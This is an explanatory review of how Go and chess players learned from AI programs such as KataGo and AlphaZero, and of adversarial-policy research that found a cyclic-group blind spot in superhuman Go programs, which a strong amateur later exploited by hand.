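For the other test, they added 600,000 moves from games that a program had played against itself, and dated them just before superhuman programs arrived. If professionals had been replaying the machine's games, their moves would no longer count as novel and the index should have risen less. The rise hardly changed, so it is unlikely that players were copying the program's own games move by move. But at 60 moves per game, the addition amounts to only about 10,000 games, all between two copies of a program. A professional is more likely to take an opening that people actually play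 and use the program to look for an improvement. The program might never enter that opening when it plays itself, in which case its answer would be missing from the added games.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes more direct evidence of convergence between people and programs, from an analysis that replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves agreed with the program's choices more and more often over that time, with a steep increase since 2017. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that people are copying the machine's solutions and keeping them in use. Copying probably explains part of the increase, but players who understood the game better would also agree with a strong program more often.

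The results are consistent with players learning in a way that is more flexible than memorising but falls short of understanding. A player might learn, for example, that a certain corner invasion works much earlier in the game than people used to think. This would improve their moves in thousands of new positions, including ones where they don't choose exactly what KataGo would. They might still be unable to explain why the invasion works or recognise when it doesn't. Professionals did not visibly improve after move 50, which fits this explanation because the later fighting depends less on patterns that apply from one game to the next.

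Researchers could test whether players understand the program's usual corner move by giving them positions where stones elsewhere on the board make it a mistake. Players who understood the move's purpose would avoid it more often than those who had learned only the pattern.

### Have openings become more alike?

If everyone studies with similar programs, they might all play the same openings. Some professionals have felt the change was dramatic. Beheim quotes a book by the professional Shibano, *Fuseki Revolution* (fuseki is Japanese for the opening), which describes standard moves disappearing and "their place being taken by new techniques invented by AI".

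Beheim measured the change with 118,348 games between human players, dating from 1600 to 2024. The main measure treats Black's first move and White's reply as an opening, ignores rotations and reflections of the board, and calculates

effective number of openings = exp(−Σ p log p)

where p is the share of games that begin with each opening and the logarithm is the natural one. If players use two openings equally often, the effective number is 2. If they use one of them in 90 percent of games, it falls to about 1.4. The database contains 256 different openings, but the eight most common cover 90 percent of the games, and the effective number for the whole period is only 11.1.

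By this measure, professional openings were least varied in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and became moderately more varied when superhuman programs arrived. So professionals had already become more alike before these programs, at least in their first two moves, probably in part because of the internet. Beheim found that variety in the postwar period fell as players went from many small communities to a few large ones, where a successful idea could spread to everybody.

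Players also copied each other long before they could copy a program. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised the eighth move of a popular opening sequence. The move had a respectable record of wins, but professionals stopped playing it shortly afterwards.

Beheim also compared the mix of openings in each year with the mix in the year before. The difference between consecutive years rose sharply in 2018, when open-source programs had just become available, and later returned to its level before AlphaGo. By then professionals' choices had stopped changing so quickly, but this doesn't mean they had gone back to their old openings. The third to fifth moves followed a similar pattern. Beheim found no new families of openings, and concludes that the change was incremental and much smaller than the one in the early 1930s, when young Japanese professionals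 experimented with radically different openings.

Professionals do seem to have settled on fewer ways to continue from at least one popular opening, which starts with Black and White each taking the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges, in neighbouring corners. Beheim followed games from this opening to the seventh move and found that the range of common continuations expanded greatly between 1992 and 2015, then contracted in the years of superhuman AI.

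Professionals had little reason to abandon their usual first two moves, because programs that had learned without any human games came to favour many of the same ones. The changes that Shibano describes could have happened a few moves later, in the corner sequences, where Beheim's yearly measures wouldn't detect them. Both accounts may therefore be right. To find out whether the whole opening has become more uniform, someone would need to calculate the effective number of corner sequences in each year's games. Beheim's database ends in July 2024, so these figures also exclude any later change.

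### Teaching a program's ideas to chess grandmasters

Game records show what players did, but researchers have to guess what the players had learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead ran an experiment in chess, described in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself the game, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

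They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task, and looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes for each position. When AlphaZero searches, it prefers one line of play and rejects others. Let z⁺ be the network's numbers for a position in the preferred line, and z⁻ the numbers for the position at the same depth in a rejected line. The researchers looked for a list of weights v such that

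v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Many lists satisfy this condition, so they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which sets most of the weights to zero. The result represents something that the preferred line has more of than the rejected ones. For ideas about avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Other positions that satisfied the same condition then served as examples of the concept.

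The researchers first filtered out candidate concepts that were not useful for teaching, which eliminated 97.6 percent of them. To test each concept, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the example positions. They trained this student network on some of the examples and tested it on others. Control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. The researchers then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from the network's representation of AlphaZero's games than from its representation of human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts.

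Each grandmaster studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept without help. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, but the concepts were not named or explained in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
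|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved. Together they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 percent after it. The final puzzles were new, so memorising solutions can't explain the improvement.

One puzzle shows the difficulty they faced. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, which justified a detour that looks like a waste of time. White could later sacrifice the queen, the most valuable piece, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two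 of four.

Schut and colleagues had trouble putting the concept into words. They describe it roughly as using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages, and admit that it isn't obvious what the example positions have in common. If the grandmasters did learn it, they learned it from examples, without a clear explanation. Go professionals could have learned from Leela Zero in the same way.

The experiment was very small. The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too low, because with eight gains, three ties and two losses adding up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, it can't be much below 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but nearly half of the gain came from one person. Schut and colleagues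 call the study a proof of concept for this reason.

Schut and colleagues also raise the possibility that the lesson primed the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. After seeing a dozen solutions no human would expect, a player might reject the natural move in the next puzzle without having learned any particular idea. They think top players are less prone to this because they already look for unusual moves. The experiment with student networks could separate the two effects, because some of the networks trained on random AlphaZero positions. The grandmaster experiment had no equivalent group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test.

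## How was a program trained to beat KataGo?

Wang and colleagues trained a program on about a million games against KataGo, and it learned to win more than 97 percent of its games at a setting where KataGo is far stronger than any human. Their program otherwise plays so poorly that a beginner can beat it. Professionals and chess grandmasters had studied programs to learn what they do well, but Wang and colleagues wanted to know what mistakes a program as strong as KataGo makes and whether an opponent could cause them deliberately.

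The researchers call their program an adversarial policy because they trained it only to beat one particular opponent, KataGo, which they call the victim.

### What the attacker is allowed to do

During a game the attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Some other attacks on game-playing programs allow more, such as one from 2022 in which researchers added two carefully chosen moves to the position before KataGo replied. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

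Unlike an ordinary player, the attacker can give KataGo's network any position and see its output, including the probability of each move. It can't see or change the network's weights. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has it. They also assume that KataGo's weights stay fixed, so it doesn't learn from its defeats. This is normally true of a Go program that someone has downloaded.

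KataGo had to have weaknesses, since nobody can compute perfect play in Go. Game theorists measure a player's weaknesses by its exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent would do against it than against a perfect player. Calculating this exactly would mean searching the whole game, which has about 10^172 possible positions. The results of a program trained to attack KataGo give a minimum for its exploitability instead, because the best possible opponent would do at least as well.

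An ordinary Go program could beat KataGo by being better at Go, if it trained for longer or searched more than KataGo did, so a win alone wouldn't reveal a specific weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much training the attacker needed along with its results. They also wanted to see it lose to players whom KataGo would beat easily.

Some researchers thought it was obvious that such an attack could work. *Adversarial policies beat professional level go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a critic who pointed out that textbooks already explain why self-play can leave a program exploitable. The team replied that most of the machine learning experts they asked beforehand had expected the attack to fail.

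### Training against a frozen opponent

The attacker learns much as KataGo did, using a network and a tree search, but it always plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. The network trains only on the attacker's own turns, because it is meant to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

The search also had to change. An ordinary search looks for the opponent's best reply, so it rejects any trap that the opponent could avoid. The attacker's search takes each reply at random from KataGo's policy network, with the probabilities that the network gives. Roughly, the two methods value a move as follows:

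ordinary search: value = min V(r)

attacker's search: value = Σ p(r) × V(r)

Here r is a possible reply, V(r) is the attacker's chance of winning after it, and p(r) is the probability that KataGo's network gives it. Suppose a move wins unless KataGo answers at one particular point, and the network gives that answer a probability of 5 percent. An ordinary search will find the answer and value the move at 0. The attacker's search values it at 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the attacker plays it.

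This prediction is accurate when KataGo plays without search, but when KataGo searches, it may find the answer that its network overlooked. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search for every imagined reply, but against a victim with 4,096 visits, the attacker's search then takes about 4,096 times as much computation. They mostly used the version without this simulated search, with 600 visits per move. It worked surprisingly well against victims that searched far more, and giving the attacker more than 600 visits didn't help.

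The attacker started as a small, randomly initialised network. It had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network of the time, and needed about a fiftieth of the computation per position. Wang and colleagues couldn't start from KataGo's weights under their own rules, and they thought a random start would make the attacker more likely to find weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo.

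But an attacker that starts as a random network loses every game against a strong opponent, which makes it hard to learn how to win. Wang and colleagues solved this partly by having the attacker predict who will own each point, as KataGo does, so that it learns something even from a lost game. They also trained it against increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, and the attacker began with an early one that played without search. In the longest run, it moved on to a stronger network each time it won more than half its games. After it reached the strongest network, the researchers increased the victim's search in stages, from 2 visits to 131,072, and required the attacker to win 75 percent of its games before each increase.

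That run took 2,223 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, just under 14 percent of the estimated minimum of 15,881 days for training KataGo. The attacker played less than 2 percent as many games as KataGo had played in training, but the later games took a lot of computing because KataGo was searching so much. A version from about halfway through the run, trained with 7.6 percent as much computing as KataGo, already won 94 percent of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

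### The passing attack

The first attacker trained only against KataGo networks without search. It learned to wall off one corner and leave the rest of the board to KataGo, apart from a few scattered stones that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo, far ahead by any human judgment, passes without capturing them. The attacker then passes too, ending the game, and wins when the score is counted.

Wang and colleagues scored the games with KataGo's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules. Gleave, McLean and colleagues explain in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) that the computer first removes stones that are certain to be dead, meaning those in territory the opponent would keep even by passing on every turn. It then gives each player a point for every stone on the board and for every empty point in a region that touches only their stones. An empty region that touches both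 colours counts for neither player.

Suppose the attacker has Black, with 30 stones around a corner that contains 50 empty points, and 15 more stones scattered across White's area. KataGo has 45 white stones, and the other 221 points are empty and connected. Two human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead, and White would win by 281 points to 80 before komi. Under the computer rules, White hasn't made the area completely secure, so the 15 stones stay on the board. The 221 empty points now touch both colours and count for neither player. Black wins by 95 points to 51.5, including White's komi of 6.5.

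This attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Its training took 20 processor-days, or 0.13 percent of KataGo's. In 250 games examined more closely, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's last move, its network always put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it was one move from losing by an average of 86 points.

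Simpler programs can also beat the same network. A hand-written program won 45 percent of its games as White by playing random moves near the edge of the board and passing when that would win. Most of the simple programs' wins came from komi, however, while the trained attacker won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

### Did KataGo lose only on a technicality?

Go players objected as soon as the first version of the paper came out in November 2022. He (2022), reporting for the technology site Synced, wrote that their main complaint was that the attacker would lose badly under more common rules. In a Reddit discussion opened by xutw21, one commenter argued that KataGo's pass was correct because it had already won the game by any human standard. Another, a 6-dan player, called the research worthless and an insult to the Go community.

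The objection is right that under human rules, two people who disagree about whether stones are dead can play on until it becomes clear, and KataGo would then capture the scattered stones. But the attack was fair, because KataGo was playing by the same rules the researchers used to score the game. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input. It was trained on many variants, and the one in the experiment was at least as common as any other. Wang and colleagues had also turned off the optional settings that make KataGo pass earlier to please human opponents.

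Part of the argument was about KataGo's modified training rules, which don't require players to capture dead stones inside completely secure territory. Kellin Pelrine, then a sceptic in the Reddit discussion and later the team's Go expert, suspected that the attack worked only because the test lacked this modification. Adam Gleave, one of the paper's lead authors, replied that the test used the same scoring code as KataGo's training, and that the territory in question wasn't secure by the rule's strict definition. A critic on LessWrong withdrew the same claim after looking up that definition.

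KataGo's behavior with search is further evidence that it was making a mistake under its own rules. With a small number of visits, it examines what happens if both players pass, finds that it loses, and plays on. If it had been following human rules, extra search wouldn't have changed its move.

That also makes the passing attack much less important, because KataGo is superhuman only when it searches. The first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported that the attacker won more than half its games against KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman". KataGo's developer tried the published positions with a little search and couldn't get the program to pass. Wang and colleagues later repeated their tests with settings closer to those of normal matches, and the attacker won only 15 percent of games against KataGo with 8 visits. A version of the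 attacker that fully simulated KataGo's search won 88 percent at 8 visits but only 8 percent at 16. These results don't support the original claim about near-superhuman play.

In the Reddit discussion, the developer called the research good and interesting overall, but also pointed out that KataGo with 64 visits is close to superhuman only in the kinds of position it knows from self-play. He expected it to need more search in positions as strange as these.

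### Taking the pass away

Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by preventing KataGo from passing while it had any legal move outside its own completely secure territory. The passing attacker lost all 1,000 games against this defended version. The defended version was only slightly weaker than the original in ordinary play, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both had 2,048 visits.

The defence created a new weakness. In some standoffs between two groups, whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should leave the position alone. The defended KataGo may have to play there because it isn't allowed to pass. One attacker learned to set up these standoffs and beat the defended version consistently, but it lost to the original KataGo. Since an attacker could beat the defended version just by exploiting this weakness, the researchers also tested their main attacker against the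 original.

### The cyclic attack

The main attacker trained against defended versions of KataGo and learned to win by capturing a huge group of KataGo's stones, a method that doesn't depend on the scoring rules.

The attacker starts with a small group that can't make two eyes. KataGo surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones join into a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. Normally the ring would be safe, because KataGo could capture the stones inside it and use the space for eyes. The attacker slowly builds a wall around the ring. KataGo now needs to capture the inner stones, break through the wall or connect the ring to a safe group. Instead it plays elsewhere until the attacker has cut off every escape and can capture the ring by filling its remaining liberties.

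Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail. KataGo had Black and 1,600 visits per move. The attacker's first moves were so poor that KataGo estimated its own win rate at over 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began to build a small group that looked dead, and elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines, leaving the centre to KataGo. At move 74 it started to use the apparently dead stones to surround KataGo's ring of stones, which took more than 100 moves. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, when it was still winning by a huge margin. According to the team's Go expert, even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a move that worked. After move 189 KataGo could no longer save the ring, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

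In most games that KataGo loses this way, it estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The attacker's estimates change much more gradually.

After about 220 million of its 545 million training steps, the attacker was beating a version of KataGo that didn't search by surrounding large groups that were running out of liberties. Most of these groups weren't rings, and the method almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Surrounding rings became the attacker's usual method at around 270 million steps, but until nearly 500 million steps it still struggled against KataGo when it used search.

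KataGo's search could detect a capture that was only a move or two away, so the attacker needed positions in which KataGo was already lost several moves before the capture. Wang and colleagues counted how many moves before the capture KataGo's position became lost. They compared 25 games that an earlier version of the attacker won against KataGo with modest search and 25 that the final version won against KataGo with 10 million visits. The average rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4, so the attacker seems to have learned to trap KataGo earlier, when the capture was further beyond the reach of its search.

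When the attack fails, the attacker usually loses by a lot, because it has given up most of the board to build the trap. In the sample games on the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker wins one by 167.5 points and loses another by 282.5, both against KataGo with 10 million visits. The team's Go expert also studied ten losses and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four, the attacker could have captured the ring but didn't, sometimes because it had predicted KataGo's reply as if KataGo weren't searching. In the other six, KataGo broke out, often with moves it might have played anyway to finish the game.

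### How often does the attack work?

Wang and colleagues gave the attacker 600 visits per move and tested it against KataGo's strongest network at the time, with these results:

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | none (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
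| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, so 4,096 visits is far more than it needs to beat the best professionals. The original KataGo lost to the attacker at least as often as the defended version did, so the attacker was not winning by exploiting the defended version's ban on passing.

More search helps KataGo. The fall in the attacker's win rate from 97 percent is too large to be chance, though the difference between 82 and 72 percent could be, since the researchers ran only 50 games at each of the two highest settings. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 72 percent figure runs from about 58 to 83 percent, so the attacker very probably wins more often than it loses even at 10 million visits. To finish these games in a reasonable time, the researchers had KataGo run 1,024 parts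 of its search at once. This makes each visit somewhat less useful, so KataGo might have done a little better with a slower search at the same number of visits.

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo's developer says programs in serious competitions use millions or tens of millions per move, so the highest setting is extreme for home use but not for a tournament between programs.

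Accounts of the research give different figures because the team kept improving the attacker. In November 2022, Wang and colleagues reported a win rate of more than 50 percent for the passing attack. They reported more than 77 percent against superhuman KataGo in January 2023, and more than 97 percent in the version of the paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year. All these figures are for KataGo as it was in 2022. Its developer has since trained it on cyclic positions, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, found that newly trained attackers could still beat it.

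### Does it beat other programs?

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). Both programs used enough search to be superhuman, with up to 40,000 visits for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF OpenGo.

These win rates are low compared with 97 percent, but an attacker that plays like a beginner should never win such a game by ordinary means. Gleave and colleagues think that even the best human players would struggle to win 1 percent of these games. The results therefore show that the other programs share the weakness to some extent. They probably understate how much, because the attacker's search kept predicting KataGo's replies while a different program was making the moves. People have since beaten both programs with the same strategy,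 and against Leela Zero they did better than the attacker had.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), a team mostly at DeepMind, independently developed a similar method. In *Approximate Exploitability*, they trained an attacker that also used its opponent's network in the search, and it learned to exploit a copy of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker won 90 percent of its Go games when AlphaZero didn't search and 65 percent when AlphaZero had 800 visits. Their estimates of AlphaZero's strength at 800 visits range from one of the world's top 300 players to slightly better than any human. The study makes it less likely that the problem is specific to KataGo's code, but AlphaZero also learned through self-play, so the study doesn't show whether a program trained in another way would have the same problem.

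### A beginner beats the attacker

Tony Wang, the paper's first author, is a novice at Go. The *Human games* page on the team's website lists two games he played against the cyclic attacker, which he won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the passing attacker twice, by more than 250 points each time.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacker. Wang and colleagues call this non-transitivity. KataGo would easily beat the novice, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo didn't play any professionals in this study, but it would almost certainly have beaten them, because it was much stronger than ELF OpenGo, which had beaten top professionals 20–0.

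Two games by one person are weak evidence, so the team also put the cyclic attacker on the Go server KGS for a month. It played over 2,300 games against the public, and KGS ranked it at about 17 kyu, 17 grades below the lowest amateur dan.

An Elo rating can't describe the attacker's strength. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits would be rated about 4,500 on a scale where the best human was rated 3,845. The attacker's score of 97.3 percent against KataGo with 4,096 visits corresponds to a lead of 623 points, which would put it above 5,100, but its results against people put it among the beginners.

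One reason to doubt the comparison is that the attacker still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves when it played people, so it prepared for replies that a human might never play. Wang and colleagues don't think better predictions would have helped much, because the attacker does poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

One of those is an early, much weaker network, which the attacker had learned to beat at the start of its training. As the attacker got better at beating the strongest network, it began to lose to the early one more often. The team's Go expert found that the early network plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, much as human beginners do. The early network probably didn't recognise the trap any better than the strongest one did, but some of those moves happened to save the group the attacker was trying to capture.

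## Can a person win with the same strategy, and are the programs still superhuman?

A strong amateur used the cyclic strategy to beat the strongest bot on KGS in 14 of 15 games, without a computer's help during play. Other people have beaten several programs the same way. In ordinary games the programs are still much stronger than any professional, so the disagreement over whether they are superhuman is mostly about what "superhuman" means.

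### Kellin Pelrine's games

The amateur was Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, who had studied the attacker's games. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, puts him at about 6 dan amateur when he was active and compares this to an international master in chess. A Financial Times article quoted by the American Go Association places him one level below the top amateur rank.

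The team's *Human games* page and the paper by Wang and colleagues give these results:

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | no handicap | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | bot received 3, 5 or 9 handicap stones | won at every handicap |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005 was a customised version of KataGo that somebody outside the team ran on KGS, where it ranked 9 dan. Press reports in February 2023, such as Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, called it KataGo. In the one game Pelrine lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Luck can't explain his record against the bot, since the 95 percent confidence interval for his win rate runs from 68 percent to almost 100. The interval for his nine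 games against Leela Zero is much wider, from about 30 to 93 percent.

The most lopsided result is Pelrine's win against a program to which he had given nine extra stones. Wang and colleagues write that a professional with that advantage would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two stones from KataGo when he beat it 2–1 in July 2026, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026).

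A reader of the LessWrong post asked whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened KataGo, since it used 100,000 visits against him and 10 million against the trained attacker. Pelrine's opponent was easier, but 100,000 visits is still nearly 800 times the roughly 128 at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman. He also played a newer network, which the team expected to be at least as strong as the one their attacker had trained against. They describe one win against each program at 100,000 visits, which shows that a person can win at that setting but not how often.

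### How did he win?

Pelrine played White in the game against KataGo with 100,000 visits. By move 36 he had built a small group towards the top right for KataGo to surround. By move 95 he had made completing the ring around it KataGo's best move. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any of its stones in that part of the board.

KataGo was right to complete the ring, and its only mistake was leaving the ring undefended afterwards. Pelrine said the danger would be "quite easy to spot" for a human, a remark that TheArticle's *Can this be true?* repeats.

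*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives step-by-step instructions for the method. The player builds a small group with barely enough room to live inside the program's area, lets the program surround it, and loosely surrounds the program's surrounding stones. The player then starts filling those stones' liberties, even if a count suggests that the program will win the capturing race. The program often plays elsewhere instead of fighting back. Pelrine called the method "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, Mezha.Media reported.

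The trained attacker follows roughly the same steps but relies almost entirely on the capture to win. Pelrine also had to build the trap, but Wang and colleagues add that a human player must secure enough of the other areas for the capture to decide the game. He lost one game on KGS because he had not done so. Because he was good at ordinary Go, he could win with a smaller capture than the attacker usually needs.

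Pelrine's traps weren't always secure. In the nine-stone game, the bot started with stones all over the board, and Pelrine's wall around the ring had many defects when he completed it at move 141. The bot could easily have made a living group inside the wall or captured some of the wall's stones, but it did neither and resigned at move 227.

Pelrine also had to predict his opponent's replies himself, whereas the attacker uses KataGo's network to predict them, which misleads it against other programs. The attacker won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, while Pelrine won 6 of 9. The comparison somewhat favors Pelrine, because Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits against the attacker and 4,096 against him. But he also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. At move 95 of that game, he took a risk to surround the ring instead of safely connecting his stones. Leela Zero could still have escaped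 at move 156 by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it didn't, and it resigned at move 199.

### Did the person win, or the computer?

One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* thought the post gave people too much credit, because a program had found the strategy through long and costly training and a person had only carried it out.

The post's author compared this to preparing for a chess game against Magnus Carlsen. If a computer found a refutation of one of Carlsen's favourite openings, and the author learned it and won, nobody would say that the computer had beaten Carlsen. The commenter replied that the case would be borderline if the preparation had involved millions of queries to a simulated Carlsen. The author answered that a player can't memorise every line, so the computer has to supply an idea general enough to use in new positions. A human trainer does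 the same, and the player still has to apply the idea at the board.

Pelrine's opponents played different moves in each game, and he had to find his own way to build the trap, judge when the bot's ring could no longer escape, and keep enough territory. He also needed patience. In one KGS game, the ring was beyond saving by move 189, but the bot played on until move 237.

The commenter is right about the discovery. For years, people could play the same bots repeatedly to look for weaknesses, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this one before.

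However, the flaw was not entirely new. In RobertJasiek's *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a discussion on the Go forum Life in 19x19, KataGo's developer David Wu recalled that when the weakness first came to light in about 2020 or 2021, he tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably MiniGo, and they all misjudged rings in the same way. Knowing this did little to help a player, because large rings that affect the result are so rare in professional games that one makes the news every few years. The attacker added a way to create such a ring on purpose from an empty board and capture it before the program's search could find the danger.

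The attacker produced moves without explanations, so people then had to work out its strategy. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions had a similar task, but Pelrine's was probably easier. The cyclic strategy ends with the capture of a huge group, which makes the purpose of the earlier moves clear.

### Who else has done it?

Wang and colleagues report that other people have independently used the strategy to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Sai is another open-source program, while FineArt is an unpublished program owned by the Chinese company Tencent. Training an attacker in the usual way requires querying the opponent's network, so outsiders couldn't have trained one against FineArt without access to its network. A person who has learned the strategy from games against KataGo can try it against FineArt without that access.

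A member of the team also pointed to a player on the Chinese video site Bilibili who appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine handicap stones. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that Pelrine later reproduced by hand several attacks on programs designed to resist the strategy.

How good a player has to be is less clear. According to the LessWrong post, its readers probably couldn't do it. But a member of the Life in 19x19 forum mentioned a 5-kyu player who had reported succeeding about two months before Pelrine's games made the news. That player would be about ten grades weaker than Pelrine. This is a second-hand report of one success, with no record of how many attempts failed, so it shows at most that a much weaker player can sometimes win.

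### Why one rating isn't enough

Before most of these wins were widely known, a commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued that the attack exposed a problem with KataGo rather than with Go programs in general, because the trained attacker rarely beat other programs.

Tony Wang, the novice who had beaten the attacker, replied for the team that even its 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo was far too high. To see why, it helps to turn the Elo formula around, so that it gives the difference in rating D for an expected score E:

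D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

For a score of 0.035, this gives

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.035 / 0.965) ≈ −576

The world's top-ranked player had a rating of 3,828 at the time. Someone who won 3.5 percent of games against that player would be rated about 3,828 − 576 = 3,252. Tony Wang's own figure was 3,245, high enough for the world's top 250, so by rating alone the attacker would be a strong professional.

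The true figure on this scale should be higher, because ELF OpenGo is stronger than any person. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version their attacker faced would be rated at least 4,395, assuming an earlier version would win at least 90 percent of its games against the best human. Subtracting 576 gives the attacker a rating of about 3,819, almost level with the world's best player. Yet the attacker lost both games to Tony Wang. If a novice were rated 2,000 points below the attacker, the formula would predict one win in 100,000 games.

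No set of Elo ratings can fit these results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the attacker. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that a player's results against one opponent predict their results against others. This works well among ordinary players, who win by being better at the same things. The attacker wins by causing one particular mistake, so its results depend almost entirely on whether its opponent makes that mistake.

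The commenter withdrew the objection. Wu had already seen Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudge rings in his own tests, and he added that an attacker trained against either program would probably beat it consistently too. Tony Wang, discussing similar tests of the Chinese programs FineArt and Golaxy, acknowledged that a misjudged position doesn't prove that an opponent can reach it in a real game. The human wins against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt are better evidence because the players had to build the trap during the game.

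The estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits depends on the same assumption. Wang and colleagues reached that figure by linking results between programs to ELF OpenGo's 20 wins against professionals. It is a reasonable guide to how KataGo would do against a professional who plays normally, but not against one who knows the cyclic strategy.

### Does "superhuman" mean unbeatable?

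*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* originally described Go as "unsolved". Readers objected that a game is solved when its result under perfect play is known, which has never been true of Go on a full-sized board. The author changed the title, having meant only that programs no longer counted as superhuman. On this view, a program isn't superhuman if people can reliably beat it, however they learned to do so. Gary Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, also took Pelrine's result as a warning about the word "superhuman", stressing that Pelrine was a strong amateur and not a professional, let alone a world champion.

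The people who built and attacked KataGo qualify the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, from July 2024, Adam Gleave said that his team had started to use "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

The two measures can differ enormously. Let W(h) be the program's chance of beating a human opponent h, and q(h) the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. Then

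average result = Σ q(h) × W(h)

worst result = min W(h)

Suppose a program wins every ordinary game, but one opponent in a thousand knows the cyclic strategy and beats it as often as Pelrine beat JBXKata005. The program would win about 99.9 percent of its games overall (0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1/15), but only about 7 percent against opponents who know the strategy. A rating based on all its games would barely reflect this weakness.

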